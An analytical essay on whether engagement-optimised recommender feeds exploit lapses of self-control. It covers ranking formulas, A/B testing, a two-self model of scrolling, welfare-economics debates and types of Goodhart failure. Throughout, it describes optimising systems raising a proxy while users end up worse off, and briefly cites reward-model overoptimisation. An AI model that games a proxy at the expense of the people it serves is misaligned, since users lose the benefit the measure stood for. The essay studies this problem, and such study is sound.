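# Does optimising for engagement exploit human psychological weaknesses? Proxies, self-control and Goodhart's law

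## What engagement measures and what the claim says

Engagement is the recorded use of a digital product, such as clicks, likes, replies, watch time, session length and return visits. Companies that run social media feeds, video sites, music services and, more recently, chatbots collect these records and tune their products to increase the numbers. Critics argue that this tuning gives people what they like but also finds and exploits predictable lapses in attention and self-control. Many add that this is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops tracking its goal once someone optimises it.

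Judging the claim requires some knowledge of what a company optimises and how. The social media feed is the best documented case.

### How a feed works

A feed is the stream of posts or videos that appears when someone opens an app. A recommender system fills it by choosing items for each user without a search query. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, describe a simplified design that many commercial systems share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the feed, a fast, rough filter narrows the remaining pool from as many as billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model then scores each candidate. A last pass compares the high-scoring items with one another so that a single topic or source does not fill the screen.

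Engagement enters at the scoring stage. X, formerly Twitter, published the code behind its "For You" feed on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and X (2026) released a fuller version in May. A neural network takes in the user's past likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each candidate post, the probability of 15 different actions. Most are favourable or neutral, such as liking, replying, clicking, lingering or following the author. Four are unfavourable: marking the post as uninteresting, muting or blocking its author, and reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

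score = Σ weight × P(action)

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. X then adjusts the scores, for instance to stop one author from dominating, and shows the posts that score highest.

The weights matter a good deal. *Recommended Selves* (Brown 2026), an article on the philosophy of recommendation, reproduces a sample formula in which a like counts 1, a comment 3, a share 10 and the expected time spent on the item 4. The formula then subtracts 10 times the probability that the item is clickbait, and makes smaller deductions for fake accounts and low-quality news.

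Suppose a teacher opens a feed, meaning to look for ten minutes. The system is ranking a friend's holiday photographs against a clip of strangers shouting at each other in a car park. It gives the photographs a 20% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a comment and no chance of a share. For the clip, it estimates 5%, 8% and 3%. If a like has a weight of 1, a comment 3 and a share 10, and the expected viewing time is the same, the photographs score 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26 and the clip scores 0.05 + 0.24 + 0.30 = 0.59. The system ranks the clip first, although the teacher is four times as likely to like the photographs. If it also put a 4% probability on the clip being clickbait and deducted 0.40 for that, the clip would score 0.19 and rank below the photographs. The probabilities are invented, but real systems use sums of this form.

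People choose those weights and sometimes change them. Arvind Narayanan reports in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that Facebook's 2018 formula weighted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like, and that the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020.

Engagement-based ranking means ordering content by the predicted chance that the user will engage with it. Few if any large feeds rank by engagement alone. The core of the formula is usually a weighted sum of engagement predictions, but the full formula often has hundreds of further terms, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper that grew out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms. The predictions are also not very good for any one person at any one moment. Narayanan notes that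 users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. The systems are better at picking out content that will hold the attention of many people or of a particular niche.

### Choosing product changes by A/B test

Companies tune much more than the order of posts. They also decide when to send notifications, whether the next video starts by itself, and what the ranking weights should be. The usual way of deciding is an A/B test. The company gives the new version to a random sample of users, keeps a comparison group on the old one, and compares the averages:

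effect = average metric with the change − average metric without it

Because chance determined who got which version, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. If the chosen metric rises and nothing else important falls too far, the change goes out to everyone. Stray and colleagues describe numerical "guardrails", which limit how much a change may worsen some other measure.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four meanings of the statement that a platform "maximises watch time". Watch time might be a goal for the whole company, as revenue or daily users often are. It might be a team's target over six to twelve months, which the team checks against a group of users who never received its new features. It might be the number the company uses to decide whether to launch a feature after a test of one or two weeks. Or it might be a term in the ranking formula. A company can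 use different measures at these levels. For example, it could remove all clicks and likes from its ranking formula but still keep features because they increased clicks in tests. Cunningham and colleagues also use "engagement" only for actions on a single item and call return visits "retention", while the broader usage of "engagement" covers both.

Short tests also miss several kinds of effect, according to Narayanan. A test can detect users who feel bad after a session and open the app less often the following week, but not a user who decides after six months that the app has done them no lasting good. By then the company has made many other changes and cannot tell which was responsible. Companies run much longer tests, but only for a few important decisions. A harm that reaches everybody, such as damage to public debate, affects both groups alike, so it doesn't show up in the difference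 between them.

### Why companies use engagement

A company may want revenue, contented users or a civic benefit, but none of these goals helps a program decide which post to show one person next, because nobody can trace the effect of that single choice on, for example, next year's revenue. Narayanan explains that engagement solves this problem because users give feedback on every post in the feed within moments, just by using the app.

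Platforms collect an enormous amount of engagement data. Narayanan estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching videos that average 20 seconds and skipping half of them, leaves records on more than half a million videos. A survey reaches a small fraction of users and collects very little from each. In 2016, YouTube's researchers said they trained on watches rather than thumbs-up ratings or questionnaires because they had orders of magnitude more data on watches.

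Engagement also tracks income. Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, point out that most social media companies charge users nothing and sell advertising, so more attention gives them more to sell. Meta (2025) told investors that its recommendation systems had raised time spent by 5% on Facebook and 10% on Threads in a single quarter, and that Reels, its short-video format, had reached an annual run rate of more than $50 billion. Meta (2026) lists its ability to maintain "users and engagement levels", along with its reliance on advertising, among the factors that could affect its results. The link is weaker in other businesses. A subscription service, for example, earns money by keeping its subscribers, and extra viewing tonight does not guarantee that they will stay.

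### What engagement stands in for

A proxy is a measurable signal that someone optimises in place of a goal that is hard to measure. Engagement is a proxy for at least two goals. One is the company's income, and the other, which the claim concerns, is the user's benefit as the user would judge it on reflection. If the teacher is still watching at half past midnight and regrets it in the morning, the company has still earned money from the advertisements. In this case engagement was a good proxy for income and a bad one for benefit, so a description of it as a failure of optimisation needs to specify whose goal was not met.

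No one disputes that engagement is an imperfect proxy for user utility. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, 2024) calls engagement signals "often only a crude proxy for user utility", since platforms rarely have data on utility itself. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) gives the obvious reasons: people reply to a post because it angers them, click on it to find out what it is, or watch out of temptation.

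Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what a person does, and stated preferences, which the person reports when asked. The teacher's revealed preference at midnight is for more car-park quarrels, while the stated preference next morning is for sleep. Brown cites Amartya Sen's argument, from the 1970s, that an observer cannot learn what a person prefers from choices alone, and applies it to a single twelve-second view of a video. The viewer may have enjoyed the video, stopped at something flashy while thinking it a waste of time, hated it and watched anyway, or looked up because a spouse had started talking. A system that records only the twelve seconds cannot distinguish these cases.

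Stated preferences also differ from the goal, because people shade their answers towards what others would approve of, and the wording of a question can change the result. The teacher's regret may be sincere, or it may partly be what teachers think they ought to say. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) gives a better account of the goal. It defines considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Brown reaches a similar view by drawing on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that the desires most a person's own are those the person wants to have. Nobody can read considered preferences or these desires directly from a server log or a questionnaire. Every test of the claim therefore uses some stand-in for reflective judgement, and much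 of the disagreement over the evidence is about which stand-in to use.

Exploitation here means raising the proxy by getting people to do things they would not endorse on reflection. Heavy use alone does not qualify, so the teacher was not exploited if they would look back on those ninety minutes and be glad of them.

The definition also doesn't require intent. Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence that uses a person's vulnerabilities to serve the manipulator's ends, but exploitation can happen without a manipulator. Social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but according to Narayanan their expertise goes into designing the interface. He says the ranking algorithms mostly look for patterns in behaviour and use very little human insight about what hooks people. X reports that it has removed every hand-written feature from its ranking system. If tired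 people keep watching quarrels, quarrels will score well late at night, even if no engineer ever thought about tiredness. Other parts of the product may well involve intent. Narayanan considers the reliance on automatic, unreflective choices in "frictionless" interfaces entirely deliberate. Intent affects how much a company is to blame, but a user can lose sleep either way.

### The claim in four steps

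The claim that optimising for engagement exploits psychological weaknesses bundles together four statements, each of which could be true or false.

1. People's behaviour departs from their reflective wishes in predictable ways. If lapses of self-control were random, they would add noise to the data and give an optimiser nothing to aim at.
2. An optimiser can find those departures. It might not, if the signals are too noisy or the range of items and designs it searches is too narrow.
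3. Using them raises the proxy while the goal falls. This would be wrong if the things that hold people's attention mostly serve them too, or if unhappy users left so quickly that the company's own numbers turned down.
4. No practical change of objective or design prevents this. One workable remedy, at a price that companies would pay or regulators would impose, is enough to refute it.

Many critics of engagement-based ranking accept the first three and reject the last. Brown writes that recommenders work against users' reflective desires "by design" because they rely on behavioural signals, but proposes recommenders that users can control and that prompt users to say what they want. Narayanan objects to engagement as the target but defends recommendation algorithms as a necessary answer to information overload. Cooper and Arnao compare a feed to a host who keeps refilling the potato chips.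 They see the underlying problem as weak competition among companies that live on advertising, which they think public policy can address.

The claim can also be read as weak or strong in scope. On the weak reading, exploitation sometimes happens, meaning that some products have gained engagement from some users by drawing out behaviour those users would disown. One well-documented case would establish this, and the remaining questions would be how common such cases are and how much harm they do. On the strong reading, exploitation happens whenever anyone optimises a proxy of this kind hard enough. No number of cases can prove that, so it needs a general argument. One case in which a company pushed an engagement measure very hard while its users stayed better off would count heavily against the strong reading.

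The strong reading also needs a definition of "hard" that does not depend on the outcome. Otherwise "hard enough" just means "hard enough to do harm", and the claim is true by definition. A reasonable candidate is optimisation pressure, meaning how intensively and widely a system searches for options that score higher. A system that draws on billions of items while repeated tests adjust its weights and interface applies far more of this pressure than one that reorders a few hundred posts from friends.

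Even the strong reading leaves room for a remedy, since a company could optimise less hard or optimise something else. "Engagement always goes wrong" implies "nothing can be done" only if every practical substitute would go wrong too. That premise has some support. Some platforms now train models to predict how users would answer a survey, and Stray and colleagues warn that these predictions are themselves proxies, which can drift away from the answers people actually give. Still, a different proxy may have different faults. For example, the weakness that keeps the teacher watching at midnight would not obviously lead the teacher to rate the evening highly the next morning.

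## When what people do differs from what they want

The teacher who opened a feed for ten minutes and was still watching at half past midnight behaved like two people, one who planned the evening and another who kept scrolling. Economists have used this idea for decades to model saving and procrastination. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) applied it to a feed and worked out what happens to users when a company makes their sessions longer.

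They begin with an analogy, also used by Cooper and Arnao, in which a guest at a party absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host, who wants the guest to be happy, takes the empty bowl as a sign that the guest loves chips, and refills it. The guest finishes that too and goes home having eaten more than they wanted. If the bowl had held salad, the refill would probably have been welcome. An empty bowl looks the same either way, so a host who relies on that sign will refill both.

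### A feed with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues call the impulsive self "system 1" and the reflective self "system 2", but they don't rely on the psychological theory that usually comes with those labels. Their user works through a stream of posts or videos one at a time. Four numbers describe the experience:

- *v*, the value of the content: the average benefit that the reflective self gets from an item while it still wants more.
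- *W*, the outside option: what the user would get from spending the same time on something else, such as sleep.
- *q*, the span: the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
- *p*, the moreishness: the chance that an item draws the user on to the next one, whether or not the reflective self wants to continue.

If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves straight on to the next one. If not, the reflective self decides whether to stay or leave.

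A session therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The user watches one item, wants a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so the wanted part has an expected length of 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1−q). Each of these items is worth v but takes up time worth W, for a net gain of v−W. Once the reflective self has had enough, the user can leave only when an item fails to catch the impulsive self. The user slides into one extra item with probability p, into a second with probability p², and so on, which makes p/(1−p) extra items on average. These bring the reflective self nothing and cost W each. Adding the two parts gives the expected session length E[T] and the expected benefit E[S]:

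E[T] = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

E[S] = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it foresees its own lapses. If E[S] would be negative, the user stays away, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose W = 1 and v = 2, so each wanted item is worth 1 more than the alternative. With q = 0.8 and p = 0, the user watches five items on average and gains 5. The company can lengthen the session by finding content that is more moreish or content that people want to watch for longer.

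| Average session length | Moreishness needed (q = 0.8) | Benefit | Span needed (p = 0) | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.875 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.90 | 10 |

Raising p to 5/6 doubles the session to ten items but reduces the benefit to zero, because the five unwanted items take away exactly as much as the five wanted ones add. Raising q to 0.9 also doubles the session, but it doubles the benefit too. A company that records average session length sees the same improvement in both cases.

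Studying the full distribution of session lengths wouldn't solve the problem either, because span and moreishness affect it in exactly the same way. Content with a span of 0.8 and a moreishness of 0.75 produces the same distribution as content with those two values swapped, but the user gains 2 from the first and nothing from the second.

If p rises even slightly above 5/6, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey" and note that people who publicly announce they are closing an account are often among the heaviest users. They prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero benefit. Sessions get longer as moreishness rises, until the benefit falls below zero and the user quits, so they are longest when the benefit is exactly zero.

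This matters for the objection that unhappy users would discipline the company by leaving. In the model they do leave, but only after the company has used up everything they gained from the product. People with better alternatives leave earlier. In the example, a user whose time is worth 1.25 per item quits once p passes 0.75, when the remaining users' sessions average eight items. A company that tracks only the remaining users' session length will see it rise while losing the people with the best alternatives. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest counting how many people come, as well as how long they stay.

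### Which content is chips and which is salad

A company chooses topics, lengths and formats, and each choice shifts p, q and v together, so it can't adjust moreishness separately. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations a "content manifold", and whether engagement is a good guide depends on its shape. If nothing available is moreish, and better items also hold people's interest for longer, then maximising session length also maximises benefit. On their poster for the paper, Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of calculus tutorials, where the most viewed may simply be the best.

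Moreish content is often also more enjoyable. Suppose that value rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, while q stays at 0.8 and W at 1. Moving p from 0 to 0.5 lengthens the session from five items to six and raises the benefit from 5 to 6. Beyond that point the benefit falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.90 and the session lasts between 13 and 14 items. Session length rises throughout, so it doesn't show when the benefit starts to fall. A company could therefore have years of experience in which more engagement meant happier users, and still make them worse off by increasing engagement further.

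Kleinberg and colleagues also prove more generally that if the content that maximises engagement is strictly worse for users than the best content available, then it is either more moreish than the best content, or longer in span and lower in value. The second case can arise even for a user with no impulsive self, so time on site can mislead without any psychological weakness. Someone who wants to fix a tap may have to watch a ten-part series when one short video would have been enough. With the example's numbers, content with q = 0.9 and v = 1.3 holds the user for ten items and yields a benefit of 3, while content with q = 0.8 and v = 2 holds the user for five items and yields a benefit of 5.

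A companion result gives conditions under which engagement is safe to maximise. Let α be the highest moreishness of any available content, and let β be the furthest that its value strays from some typical level v₀. With W = 1, the benefit that users lose when the company maximises engagement is at most

2β × (session length under the best content) + α(v₀+β)/(1−α)

With α = 0.1, β = 0.05, v₀ = 2 and a best session of five items, the loss is at most about 0.73, out of a benefit of around 5. With α = 0.8, the formula allows a loss of more than 8, so it gives no useful guarantee. Engagement is therefore a sound target when none of the content is very moreish and all of it is of similar value. A library of lectures might meet those conditions, but a short-video app hardly does.

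Most feeds mix several kinds of content, and a feed's moreishness is the average of theirs, weighted by their shares of the feed. A feed that is half science videos with a moreishness of 0.2 and half celebrity gossip videos at 0.8 has a moreishness of 0.5. The company can raise that figure by showing more gossip and less science, without adding any new videos.

Kleinberg and colleagues also extend the model to a site that shows several previews, from which the user picks one. More previews give the reflective self better things to choose from, but they also make it more likely that one of them catches the impulsive self first. If each preview has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of five will is 67%. A company that picks the number of previews by testing which gives the longest sessions will usually show more than is best for the user. There are exceptions, because more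 choice can also make the reflective self fussier and quicker to leave.

### A company that wants only to help

This problem does not depend on a profit motive. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a company whose sole aim is to benefit its users, but which can observe T and not S, so it mistakes longer sessions for happier ones. The same error would remain if subscriptions replaced advertising, if a charity ran the platform, or if a well-meaning outsider built a browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed according to the user's past activity. Commercial motives can make the problem worse, since a company that earns money from unwanted viewing has little reason to look for it.

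*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) generalises the point with a hypothetical "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner has a weakness for Doritos, so keeps only a few small bags in the house. The pantry learns that Doritos run out quickly and orders many large bags. People often manage their weaknesses by arranging their surroundings, and an optimiser that learns only from consumption can undo the arrangement without anyone intending it.

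They call this an inversion problem because the system has to work backwards from behaviour to a state of mind, much as a submarine's crew infers the shape of the sea floor from sonar echoes. The crew can do this because physics explains how sound travels through water, and more echoes would be useless without that physics. By the same argument, more clicks without a theory of why people click will improve predictions of clicking and little else. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) adds that the data are biased, because signals that people produce in great volume disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. If so, more data could make a company more confident in a wrong conclusion about what people want.

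Kleinberg and colleagues show that even a modest survey of satisfaction after each session can reveal which kind of content a company has. If span exceeds moreishness, satisfaction eventually rises with session length, because the longest sessions are mostly ones that people wanted. If moreishness exceeds span, satisfaction falls once sessions pass a certain length. The company can then rely on its engagement data where they agree with the survey and distrust them elsewhere. Break reminders can serve a similar purpose, because if many people leave as soon as one appears, they were probably no longer there by choice.

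Even so, eliminating unwanted viewing would be a poor target. A user who never opens the app would meet it. Also, in the example where value rises with moreishness, the user is best off at p = 0.5, which includes one unwanted item per session.

### What the model assumes

The model is deliberately simple. It draws every item from the same pool, and the user can't predict an item's appeal from the one before, whereas real feeds put the strongest candidates first and respond to what the user has just watched. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the reflective self is as likely to want more after the fiftieth item as after the first, although they find similar behaviour when the reflective self's interest declines steadily.

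The model also assumes that users don't change, so p, q and v stay the same even after a month of heavy use. This rules out habit formation, in which use now raises use later. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore distinguish moreishness from addiction, since in economic models of addiction, past consumption changes how much a person enjoys the next dose and how bad it feels to go without.

Foresight is the assumption that most limits the harm. The user need not know p, q and v, but must correctly estimate what a visit will be worth overall. Optimisation can therefore take away the platform's whole benefit, but nobody in the model ends up worse off than if the platform did not exist. Without foresight, users can end up worse off. At p = 0.9, with the other numbers as in the first example, a session lasts 14 items and leaves the user worse off by 4. A teacher who opens the app each night expecting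 to watch five items will keep returning despite losing out each time. People can also land in a feed without deciding to, for instance through a video embedded on another site, so the reflective self has no chance to refuse. How well people foresee their own use is a question for experiments, and the answer largely determines whether they only miss out on a benefit or end up worse off than they would without the platform.

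Kleinberg's users also never try to train the feed. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models users who can. The reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, the impulsive self decides for how long, and the algorithm updates its estimate of what kind of user this is. One of Shirali's examples is a person who plays calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting.

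To steer the algorithm, the user has to make the tempting item hold their attention for less time on average than the better one. If the singer's songs hold the listener for ten minutes on average and calm music for four, the listener must refuse the singer more than 60% of the time. Shirali finds that giving up this enjoyment now for better recommendations later is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and the necessary horizon can be long. Users with a shorter horizon end up serving the algorithm's objective instead of their own. Adding a button that takes a little effort to press and signals "I don't really want this" shortens the necessary horizon considerably. Users can therefore correct a feed in principle, but doing so requires patience that people with poor self-control lack.

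### Which self should count

All these results depend on treating the reflective self's preferences as the ones that count. Kleinberg and colleagues openly treat system 2's preferences as the person's "actual" ones. This is a value judgement, and the algebra doesn't justify it. If the impulsive self's enjoyment also counted, the five extra items in the first example would not be a pure loss, since each followed an item that had appealed to the impulsive self.

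Many economists would object to taking sides at all. They usually judge people's welfare by their choices, and on one reading of that practice, choices deserve respect simply because they are the person's own, whatever lies behind them. Nobody then has to decide how other people should spend their time. Recommenders can also do well by this standard. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, who estimated that personalised rankings brought shoppers substantial gains over a bestseller list, though some gained far more than others. They measured consumer surplus, which economists normally infer from what people choose, so the result will be less convincing to anyone who doubts that choices are a good guide to welfare.

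Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that quick, automatic responses are mostly very valuable, and can work better than deliberation in familiar, predictable settings. A person who laughs at a clip without asking whether it was worth the time has not obviously made a mistake.

The same person can want opposite things at different times. Suppose that another hour of clips has a value of 6 to the teacher, that the resulting tiredness the next day is a harm of 8, and that the teacher gives anything in the future only 70% of its full weight. In the afternoon, both the clips and the tiredness are in the future, so the balance is 0.7 × 6 − 0.7 × 8 = −1.4, and the teacher plans an early night. At midnight, only the tiredness is in the future, so the balance is 6 − 0.7 × 8 = 0.4, and the teacher keeps watching. Economists call this present bias. The calculation shows only that the teacher's preferences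 change between afternoon and midnight, not that either preference is an error, although the word "bias" suggests one.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, looked for a way to judge such cases without inventing a hidden "true" preference. Under their rule, one option is better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available, whatever the hour, screen layout or list order. If the teacher would pick a friend's photographs over a scam advertisement at any time of day, the photographs are better. But the teacher's choice between stopping and watching more changes from afternoon to midnight, so the rule ranks neither option above the other. Some people would trust the afternoon choice because it is free of temptation, while others would trust the midnight choice because, in Bernheim and Rangel's words, "reward is properly appreciated only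 in the moment". Bernheim and Rangel conclude that the pattern of choices can't settle which one to trust.

Bernheim and Rangel reject the idea that the teacher could settle the matter by choosing which self to obey, for example by installing an app that locks the phone at eleven. The teacher has to install the lock in advance, so it is one more choice from a distance, and it cannot show that choices from a distance deserve priority. This weakens the popular evidence that people pay for devices that limit their own use. Such purchases show what people want when they plan ahead, but not whether that preference should override what they want in the moment.

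Bernheim and Rangel offer a way to resolve some cases where a person's choices conflict. An analyst may set aside a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options because of inattention, faulty memory or a wrong forecast. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left and steps in front of a car coming from the right, without wanting to be hit. They define a mistake as a choice that was made under such a misunderstanding and contradicts the person's clear-headed choices. For people whose choices are nearly all suspect, such as young children, they would let an analyst substitute the choices of similar people who can judge for themselves.

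In Kleinberg's model, the impulsive self carries the user on "without considering leaving the platform". A teacher who loses track of the time at midnight and never thinks of stopping has failed to notice an option, and on Bernheim and Rangel's terms there is a case for setting that choice aside. A teacher who looks at the clock, thinks about tomorrow and plays another clip anyway has noticed that option, but session data record both evenings the same way.

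Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that people always have a true preference to recover. They accuse behavioural economists of imagining a perfectly rational person trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They argue that dual-process psychology offers little support for this picture. The slow, deliberate system probably evolved later, to assist the fast one, and there is no particular reason to expect it to have a complete and consistent set of preferences of its own.

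They illustrate the point with a character called SuperReasoner, who has unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control but otherwise the same feelings as an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner knows everything about the health effects of fruit and the pleasures of cake, but he may still have no answer to which is better overall. If so, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is in front, as Joe does. Some late-night viewing may be like this. There may be no answer to whether the teacher "really" preferred a clip to a chapter of a novel, and in that case it makes little sense to say that the feed thwarted the teacher's true preference.

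Infante and colleagues' argument is weaker where there is an outside standard for judging a choice. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe algorithms that learn to read X-rays by copying radiologists, who may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. We can call the tired readings worse because the patient either has the illness or doesn't. Infante and colleagues accept something similar for households that pick an expensive energy tariff when a rival sells the same electricity for less. But they see no such standard for choosing between an apple and a Mars bar, and most choices about what to watch are more like that one.

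The reflective self is also less stable than the two-self model implies. Infante and colleagues cite a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Some chose after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most would have been hungrier. For snacks arriving at the same hour, the late-afternoon choosers were more likely to pick something unhealthy. All of them were choosing a week ahead, when the reflective self should be in control, but their choices still depended on how hungry they were when they chose.

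Asking people how they feel afterwards also has problems. People rate their satisfaction with their lives differently depending on what the questioner has just brought to their attention. A survey that opens with questions about screen time may therefore produce some of the regret it records. Bernheim finds serious conceptual difficulties both in inferring well-being from choices and in measuring it directly.

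Uncertainty about what people want makes the charge of paternalism harder to answer. Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good, and a company or regulator that shortens sessions on behalf of the reflective self appears to be doing that. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised gently steering people's choices in *Nudge*, reply that they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sugden (2016) argues that they switch between two meanings of this phrase. The loose meaning covers almost any policy and so doesn't rule out paternalism, while the strict one requires that people want to make the choices they are nudged towards, which is true in far fewer cases than Thaler and Sunstein have in mind. Sugden (2017) defended this criticism against Sunstein's counter-arguments.

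Sugden himself proposes judging arrangements by the opportunities they give people, without reference to people's preferences. In a reply to critics of his book *The Community of Advantage*, he holds that opportunity comes before welfare. By that standard, an endless feed with a visible way out looks fairly innocent, however late people stay on it. Bernheim's (2021) *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* answers Sugden's criticisms of the field and argues that the opportunity approach has its own limitations. An obvious worry about feeds is that a way out is worth little to someone who never thinks of taking it.

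Infante and colleagues also offer a compromise, in which economists could keep their models of preference as simplifications without claiming to have found what people secretly want. Kleinberg's reflective self can also serve as a simplification. The formulas still show how a company can lengthen sessions while keeping users from doing what they planned, and readers can decide for themselves how much weight to give a plan against a pleasure.

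The two camps come closest to agreeing about people who repeatedly try to stop and fail. Infante and colleagues allow that a model with two selves is "perhaps reasonable" for drug users in that position, and Bernheim and Rangel designed their method partly with addiction in mind. They cite neuroscience suggesting that cues linked to a drug distort the brain's forecasts of reward, which is a reason to discount choices made when those cues are present. A heavy user of a feed who tries to cut down, fails, and still wants to cut down the next day would be a comparable case, though it would take separate evidence to show that the feed distorts judgement in the same way. Someone who only says in a survey that they should probably watch less is a much weaker case.

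## How a proxy comes apart from its goal when it is optimised

In the two-self model, a company can benefit its users at first by making sessions longer, then make them worse off by continuing to do so. Critics of engagement-based ranking usually attribute this reversal to Goodhart's law. That term covers several mechanisms, some of which would operate even if nobody had trouble with self-control.

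The British economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audits of British universities.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, made a similar claim at around the same time as Goodhart, and arguably earlier. He argued that the more heavily people rely on a social statistic when making decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. He gave the example of school tests. Scores are a fair guide to achievement while teachers aim at general competence, but once teachers aim at the scores, the scores stop being a fair guide and the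 teaching suffers. Goodhart's wording allows for a fairly harmless failure, in which a company can no longer learn much about its users from engagement. Campbell's law adds that the activity itself is damaged, which is closer to what critics of feeds allege.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Neither law had a formal definition, so later writers have used both names loosely. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a proxy and its goal to collapse. They distinguish four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

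Regressional failure comes from random error. Suppose a phone plays a cookery video to an empty kitchen for twenty minutes. The video's watch time goes up, although it did nobody any good. A company that picks the videos with the highest watch time will pick some that were good and some that were merely lucky, so its picks will be less good than their numbers suggest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the shortfall when benefit and noise are independent and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution:

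expected benefit above average = proxy above average × Var(benefit) / (Var(benefit) + Var(noise))

Here Var is the variance, a measure of spread, and the noise averages zero. If benefit and noise have equal variance, a video that scores 4 points above average has an expected benefit only 2 points above average. Manheim and Garrabrant call this type unavoidable, since no measure is exact. But a video that scores 6 still has a higher expected benefit than one that scores 4, and the same pattern holds however high the scores go.

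Extremal failure happens when a relationship that holds for ordinary values breaks down at extreme ones. The original estimate may have been too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or conditions may change past some threshold, as when the wind blows harder than an instrument can register. A company might find that people who watch for thirty minutes a day are happier with its app than people who watch for ten. If it then pushes users towards four hours, it is relying on a pattern it never observed at that level.

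In causal failure, someone changes the proxy without changing the goal. People who enjoy an app tend to open it often, so how often they open it is a reasonable sign of enjoyment. If the company sends more notifications, people open the app because their phone buzzed. They open it more often but enjoy it no more, so how often they open it becomes a worse sign of enjoyment. Manheim and Garrabrant's own example is a teacher who alters the grades.

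Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Similarly, some creators who learn that a feed rewards comments put deliberate mistakes in their posts so that viewers will correct them.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post about an earlier version of this scheme, argues that regressional failure isn't Goodhart's law. The best basketball player may be shorter than many people who play badly, but height is still a useful measure of ability if seven-footers are better on average than people of six foot three. The post suggests keeping the term for failures that go beyond this ordinary inaccuracy. It also objects that the adversarial type is very broad, and that it's hard to show that the types don't overlap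 when this one is defined by agents and others by statistics. Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had already said the adversarial type needed more work, and that failures involving several agents are single-agent failures caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

Ordinary noise of the regressional type makes a company overestimate how much good it is doing, but it can't by itself make users worse off as engagement rises. Pointing out that engagement is an imperfect measure is therefore not enough to show that optimising it does harm.

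### A weakness as a second cause

A person may keep watching because the videos are good, or because they find it hard to stop. Engagement therefore has at least two causes, plus noise:

engagement = benefit + pull of the weakness + noise

Manheim and Garrabrant call this structure an "ignored additional cause". If the extra cause behaves like ordinary random error, it only worsens the regressional shortfall. If it behaves differently, for example by growing sharply beyond some point, the failure becomes extremal. If someone with a reason to raise the measure finds the extra cause and uses it to do so, Manheim and Garrabrant class the result as a cobra effect. Exploitation best fits the last two cases.

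Noise mostly disappears in a large test, but the effect of a psychological weakness remains. The cookery video's watch time will probably be back to normal tomorrow, and averaging over a million viewers removes almost all such accidents. If tired people find it hard to stop watching quarrels, a larger test will confirm that quarrels raise watch time. The company can't create more luck, but it can strengthen the effect of a weakness, on purpose or by trial and error, by showing more quarrels or redesigning the screen.

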